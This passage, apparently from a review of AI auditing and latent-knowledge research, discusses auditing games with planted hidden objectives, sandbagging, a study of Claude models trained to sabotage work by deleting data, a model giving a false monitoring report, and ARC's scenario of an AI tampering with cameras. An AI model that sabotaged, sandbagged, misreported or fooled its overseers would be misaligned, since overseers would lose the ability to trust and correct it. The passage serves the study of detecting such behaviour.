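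The effect of damage was inconsistent too. For the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models with better medical knowledge, while for the gender bias, it revealed less in models with better chat quality. All of these findings are correlations, but one still can't correct the success rates for artificial training by subtracting a fixed amount.

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to blend the trained weights with the original ones:

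$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one model with an age bias, the bias was about as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, while the model's other abilities moved back toward the original model's as $q$ fell. The damage to those abilities can therefore be partly separated from the planted trait.

### What the auditors know beforehand

Auditors of models with planted behaviours usually know that there is something to find. In the reward-model game, the agent's instructions are to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, which presupposes that the model is misaligned. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none. Wang and colleagues begin by giving their auditor ten answers that show the model's bias.

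The people who build auditing tools know even more about the models. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of their 56 models. Taylor and colleagues ran a sandbagging game, in which some of the models deliberately underperformed, and several methods looked promising, including SAEs and probes. But they tried these methods only after learning which models were underperforming, and they warn that the results are weak evidence that the methods would have been enough to win the game.

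Planted and natural traits may also differ inside the model. Some of the sandbagging models learned from prompts that told them to underperform. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the game, suggests that a real sandbagger might not think of itself as underperforming on purpose. A tool that looks for that thought could then succeed on the planted model and fail on the real one. The same problem could affect the reward-model game, where the model was trained on documents that named and described its biases. A model that picked up similar habits from ordinary training might have no concept of "reward-model bias" for a verbalizer to report.

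There is a reasonable case for using planted traits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue that exploiting reward models is a known problem in frontier models. They also argue that their copy of the planted model has internalized its objective, because the objective generalizes and withstands attempts to expose it through conversation alone. Researchers can also let a trait develop under realistic conditions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* studies models that become misaligned after learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. If the training resembles what might produce a misaligned model in practice, the internal representations should be roughly similar too.

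This is probably the best way to make the results carry over, but it weakens the game's main advantage, which is that researchers know the hidden objective. The less directly they write a trait into the training data, the less sure they can be of exactly what the model learned, so their supposed answer becomes another hypothesis to test. Szablewski and colleagues compromised by working a habit into the original training data, so they still knew what an audit should find.

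There is also some evidence from traits that nobody planted deliberately. An NLA helped to find the faulty training data behind Claude's sudden switches into Russian. But that behaviour was visible and only its cause was unknown, which made it easier to investigate than an objective that has no visible effects.

### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of models have a hidden objective, and that an audit finds it with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has one anyway is

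$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

In the reward-model game, the best result without training data was roughly $d = 15\%$. With $p = 10\%$, a clean audit at that detection rate lowers the probability to 8.6%. With $d = 90\%$, it would lower it to 1.1%. So finding nothing is informative only if the audit would probably have found the trait had it been there. Researchers can estimate $d$ for planted traits, but they have to assume that it is similar for traits that arise naturally.

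Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, estimated how much a clean result from Anthropic's own audits can be trusted. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and included two versions without this training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who normally does this job in Anthropic's audits had two hours to judge all five models. The audit tested behaviour and used no interpretability tools. The researcher identified every model correctly and put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs.

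On its own, the automated auditor caught only one of the three sabotaging models. The transcripts contained clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and even statements that they intended it, but the auditor lost these when it summarized thousands of transcripts.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage the company. They don't extend this conclusion to a model that hides its sabotage or behaves well when it recognizes a test. Even for the two models without sabotage training, the researcher could say only that sabotage was less than 50% likely. One of these two models had given a clearly false report while monitoring another system. Nobody had planted this fault, so there was no answer key for it.

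## Explanations of knowledge that no supervisor has

In that last audit, a person who read the transcript could see that the report was false, even though nobody had planted it. Supervisors may not be able to recognize a false report about a model that knows more than they do. They would most like to learn the things they don't know, but they have no answers to those questions that they could use to train or test an explanation.

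The standard statement of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Latent knowledge is what a model has learned about the world but doesn't show in its output.

### A diamond in a vault

ARC imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look as good as one that stops a thief.

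The predictor's internal state seems to contain information about the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. ARC wants to extract this information with a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes that people fully understand, in the hope that it will also report the predictor's information correctly for other scenes.

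Two different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and reports its location. The human simulator instead reports what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

| Scene | Where the diamond is | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
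|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | In the vault | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief visibly takes it | Gone | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | Gone | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect fake image | Gone | None that anyone can trust | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters have the same training loss because they agree on every scene with a reliable label. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

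This choice is like the one between "French" and "accented letters", which a researcher could settle by adding Spanish sentences. But settling this choice would require a scene like the last one in the table, which nobody could label correctly.

### Attempts to find better labels

ARC treats the problem as a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for any plausible case where it fails. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. The person who planned the tampering knows what happened, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer now gets some answers wrong. But a reporter could instead imitate a viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would pass the new training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

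In the next proposal, AI assistants teach people what the predictor knows. ARC replies that this might take far more computation than training the predictor did, and it wants a solution that needs only a little extra computation. People could instead try to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model may contain nothing they recognize as a "diamond", and then they couldn't use it to label the scenes.

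Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions, describes a proposal that targets the human simulator more directly. If two worlds produce identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other, the human simulator must give the same answers in both. Training could therefore reward a reporter for answering differently in the two worlds. This would count against a pure human simulator, but a reporter's answers could differ and still be wrong.

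Training would not necessarily produce a human simulator. ARC says that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and that translating the predictor's understanding may well be the most natural way to answer questions. ARC considers the worst case because a method that works on today's models could fail, with little warning, soon after models surpass their supervisors. Most later work has used probes to try to measure how often training produces a human simulator in practice.

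### Consistency in place of labels

If human labels are the problem, one option is to look for truth inside a model without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do this using only a logical property of truth, which is that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They expected that few other things a model represents would have this property.

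Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), begins by answering each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activation for each version. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. It then trains a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true. With $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ for the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" versions of question $i$, the loss is

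$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

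The first two rows have the same loss, so the method can split the statements into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues suggest a way to choose the true group without labels, but in their tests they used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of these datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt.

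In the most relevant test, each prompt came after a series of wrongly answered questions, which were meant to make the models continue with wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would hope for this result from a method that reads a model's knowledge instead of its output. But the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

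### Other features that are just as consistent

The theory behind CCS didn't last long. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can reach the best possible loss. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and suppose that a probe outputs

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1-h$$

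The first term of the loss is then $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$. The second is also 0, because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0.

For example, let $h$ be 1 when a question mentions an animal. This probe correctly answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and "no" to "Is 22+59=237?". It also wrongly answers "yes" to "Are cats reptiles?", yet its answers are still perfectly consistent. The proof shows that if CCS finds truth, consistency can't be the reason, so the result must depend on which features happen to be prominent in the activations. It doesn't show that a linear probe could learn from a real model's activations whether a question mentions an animal.

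Farquhar and colleagues then made another feature prominent by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. They ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, or chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

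A second experiment tests something closer to ARC's worry. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. CCS and two other label-free methods mostly learned to predict Alice's opinion, even though the prompt included the review itself. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions where it mattered. Each of these probes is a small human simulator, because its output tracks what someone believes instead of what is true.

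Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem, because a model that can imitate people has to represent what those people believe. They also found that CCS made much the same predictions as a method that uses only the main direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ, so the consistency loss contributed little.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), by Laurito and colleagues, proposes a fix for the method. It groups the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average, which should largely remove a feature like "Banana". This can help if a distracting feature splits the data into clear groups, but the method still has no way to distinguish truth from the other features that remain.

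### Models trained to err on cue

Whereas Farquhar and colleagues changed the prompts, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models, one for each combination of eight open models and twelve sets of questions. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition questions, a sum counts as correct for Bob if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 34 is 56.

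The team called the easiest quarter of each set "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". For sums, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. They trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Alice's answers are correct, so a probe could score perfectly in training by reading either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. On Bob's questions, these two answers differ.

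The best probe, which was trained with labels on pairs like those in CCS, had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. The floor was 0.53, for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, for a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. So the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and a probe trained on easy questions could find it. Probes worked best in the middle layers, because those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead of the right answer.

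The label-free methods were disappointing. When the team trained CCS only on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. Label-free methods are useful because they can also be trained on questions nobody can grade, but when the team did this with CCS, it recovered only 15%. Its one advantage over probes trained with labels was that it rarely ended up following the model's output.

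Mallen and colleagues also tried detecting anomalies without working out the right answer, an approach that ARC describes in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. They recorded how the probes at all layers responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the responses to a new question were by comparison. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

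These results are encouraging, but Bob isn't much like ARC's human simulator. He makes mistakes even on easy questions, where a person could catch them, whereas a human simulator is right about everything that people can check. His mistakes also follow a simple rule that the team added by fine-tuning. As with the planted objectives in auditing games, artificial errors like these may be easier to detect than natural ones.

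### Three conditions that benchmarks leave out

By 2026 the field had two families of methods. Unsupervised elicitation, such as CCS, uses unlabeled examples of the real task, while easy-to-hard generalization uses labeled examples of an easier task. Both had done well on standard datasets, but *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that these datasets are too convenient because truth is usually the most prominent feature, half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer that the model can give. The team built datasets that lack each of these conveniences and tested both families on Llama 3.1, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version. For easy-to-hard generalization, the easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger.

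To make other features prominent, they took school-level maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a character to the prompt who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

In the other tests of this kind, the distracting feature was already in the data. One dataset labels political statements by factual correctness and, separately, by political leaning, and the two labels are unrelated. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, almost every method produced answers that matched political leaning better. In another dataset, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, and nearly every method tracked toxicity at least as closely. These results answer a natural objection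 to Farquhar and colleagues, that real data don't contain randomly inserted words like "banana".

Unbalanced data should be a problem for CCS because of the averages it subtracts. If every solution in the training set is correct, "Yes" is always true and "No" is always false, so subtracting the averages removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. CCS did become much worse when the training set had only correct solutions. The same argument applies to a training set with only incorrect solutions, but there CCS did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the team.

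They also tested unbalanced data on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. A company looking for sabotage would have mostly harmless examples, so they trained on sets that were 99 or 100% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe then had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on the smaller one. It is remarkable that a probe trained on comparing numbers can recognize malicious commands. The balance of the command data can't affect this probe because it never trains on those data.

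To test questions without a definite answer, the team mixed maths solutions with political opinions. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the opinions scores near the middle. The team measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. A method equally confident about both would get roughly 50%, and an ideal one would get close to 100%. Every method in the two families was below 60%, including some that judged the maths well. According to the team's blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, one prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods learned to tell maths from politics, partly because the mixture was so artificial.

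### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better in two ways. The first was to combine the families by training a probe on both the CCS loss for the hard task and labels for the easy task. The unlabeled data would show which features were prominent in the real task, and the labels would rule out the irrelevant ones. The second was to combine up to 256 probes or principal components, in case one of the less prominent features was truth. They weighted these either by how well they agreed with one another or by how well they performed on the easy task.

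Both ideas helped sometimes. Only combinations of principal components followed factual correctness more than political leaning on the political statements, but they didn't avoid the distraction in the online comments. No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The team tried Laurito and colleagues' repair on some of the data, and it didn't change their conclusions.

If anything, the tests favoured the label-free probes, because the team used the correct answers to decide which end of each probe meant "true" and picked the layer where CCS worked best on the original maths problems. The result is still limited. The team didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model or consider a model that deliberately interferes with the method, and the models answered without any written reasoning.

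These failures would be hard to notice in use. Suppose a company wants to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't spot, and it trusts a probe mainly because the probe did well on school maths. If the probe had learned some other feature, it would still produce confident scores, and the company would have no correct answers to check them against.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

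In one case, researchers extracted knowledge from a system that surpasses every human, and could check that they had. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the study to work on finding latent knowledge without labels, since both look for directions that separate contrasting pairs.

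When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and estimates how good each one is. The team compared the continuation it preferred with clearly worse ones from the same position. With $z_t^+$ for the network's activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for the activation at the same point in a worse line, they looked for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

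The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the worse one at every step. Minimizing $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, makes most of them zero. The team calls each such vector a concept. For cases where the preferred line avoids something, they reversed the inequality. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

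This produced many vectors, most of which were useless or familiar. The team first filtered them by teachability. For each concept, they collected positions that fit it and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of those positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as it should if the concept was real. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

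The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran AlphaZero's games and games between grandmasters through the network and found the main directions of the activations in each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games, which removed another 27.1%. This filter compares what AlphaZero plays with what people play, so it could count an idea as new if grandmasters understand it but rarely use it.

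In a position that illustrates one of the surviving concepts, the natural move is to bring a bishop to e3, and the grandmaster chose it. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and only then retreats to e3. This seemingly minor detour leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still be better. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose. Strong players know each part of this plan, but the grandmaster was surprised to see them combined.

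### Four grandmasters

The four players were current or former world champions, though the paper doesn't give their names or world titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the team randomly split the puzzles between the first and last stages.

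| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The paper gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported improvement of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

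The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But there were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still unlikely to be chance, but it is much weaker evidence, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

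The grandmasters also had no control group. The team trained some of the student networks on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it because they already look for unobvious ideas. Without a control group, we can't tell how much the concept vectors contributed beyond choosing interesting puzzles.

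Another weakness is that the study counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. A grandmaster who found a different move of equal strength would have been marked wrong, and grandmasters could have learned to pick AlphaZero's moves by imitating its style without understanding it. The players' comments do suggest some understanding, since one player explained in detail what a puzzling queen move accomplished.

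### Why chess allows a check

AlphaZero's move is a reasonable answer key only because there is independent evidence that AlphaZero is good at chess. Chess has fixed rules, every game has a result, and ratings based on those results measure a player's strength. People can see that the side playing a move keeps winning without understanding the move. Centuries of recorded games also give a fairly good idea of what people already know. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly for these reasons and point out that new ideas are harder to validate at the frontiers of science or medicine.

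Chess also lets people test an explanation in detail. If someone says that the queen sacrifice works because of the advanced pawn, anyone can put the pawn back and play out the position. The grandmasters' task was also easier than a reporter's because they learned from examples, so nobody had to put AlphaZero's concepts into words. The authors admit that their own descriptions may miss part of the concepts.

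A chess program can't make a lost game look like a win, but in ARC's vault, everyone who watches the footage gives full marks to a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. A question about the diamond needs an answer in words, and people can't tell from the footage whether that answer is true.
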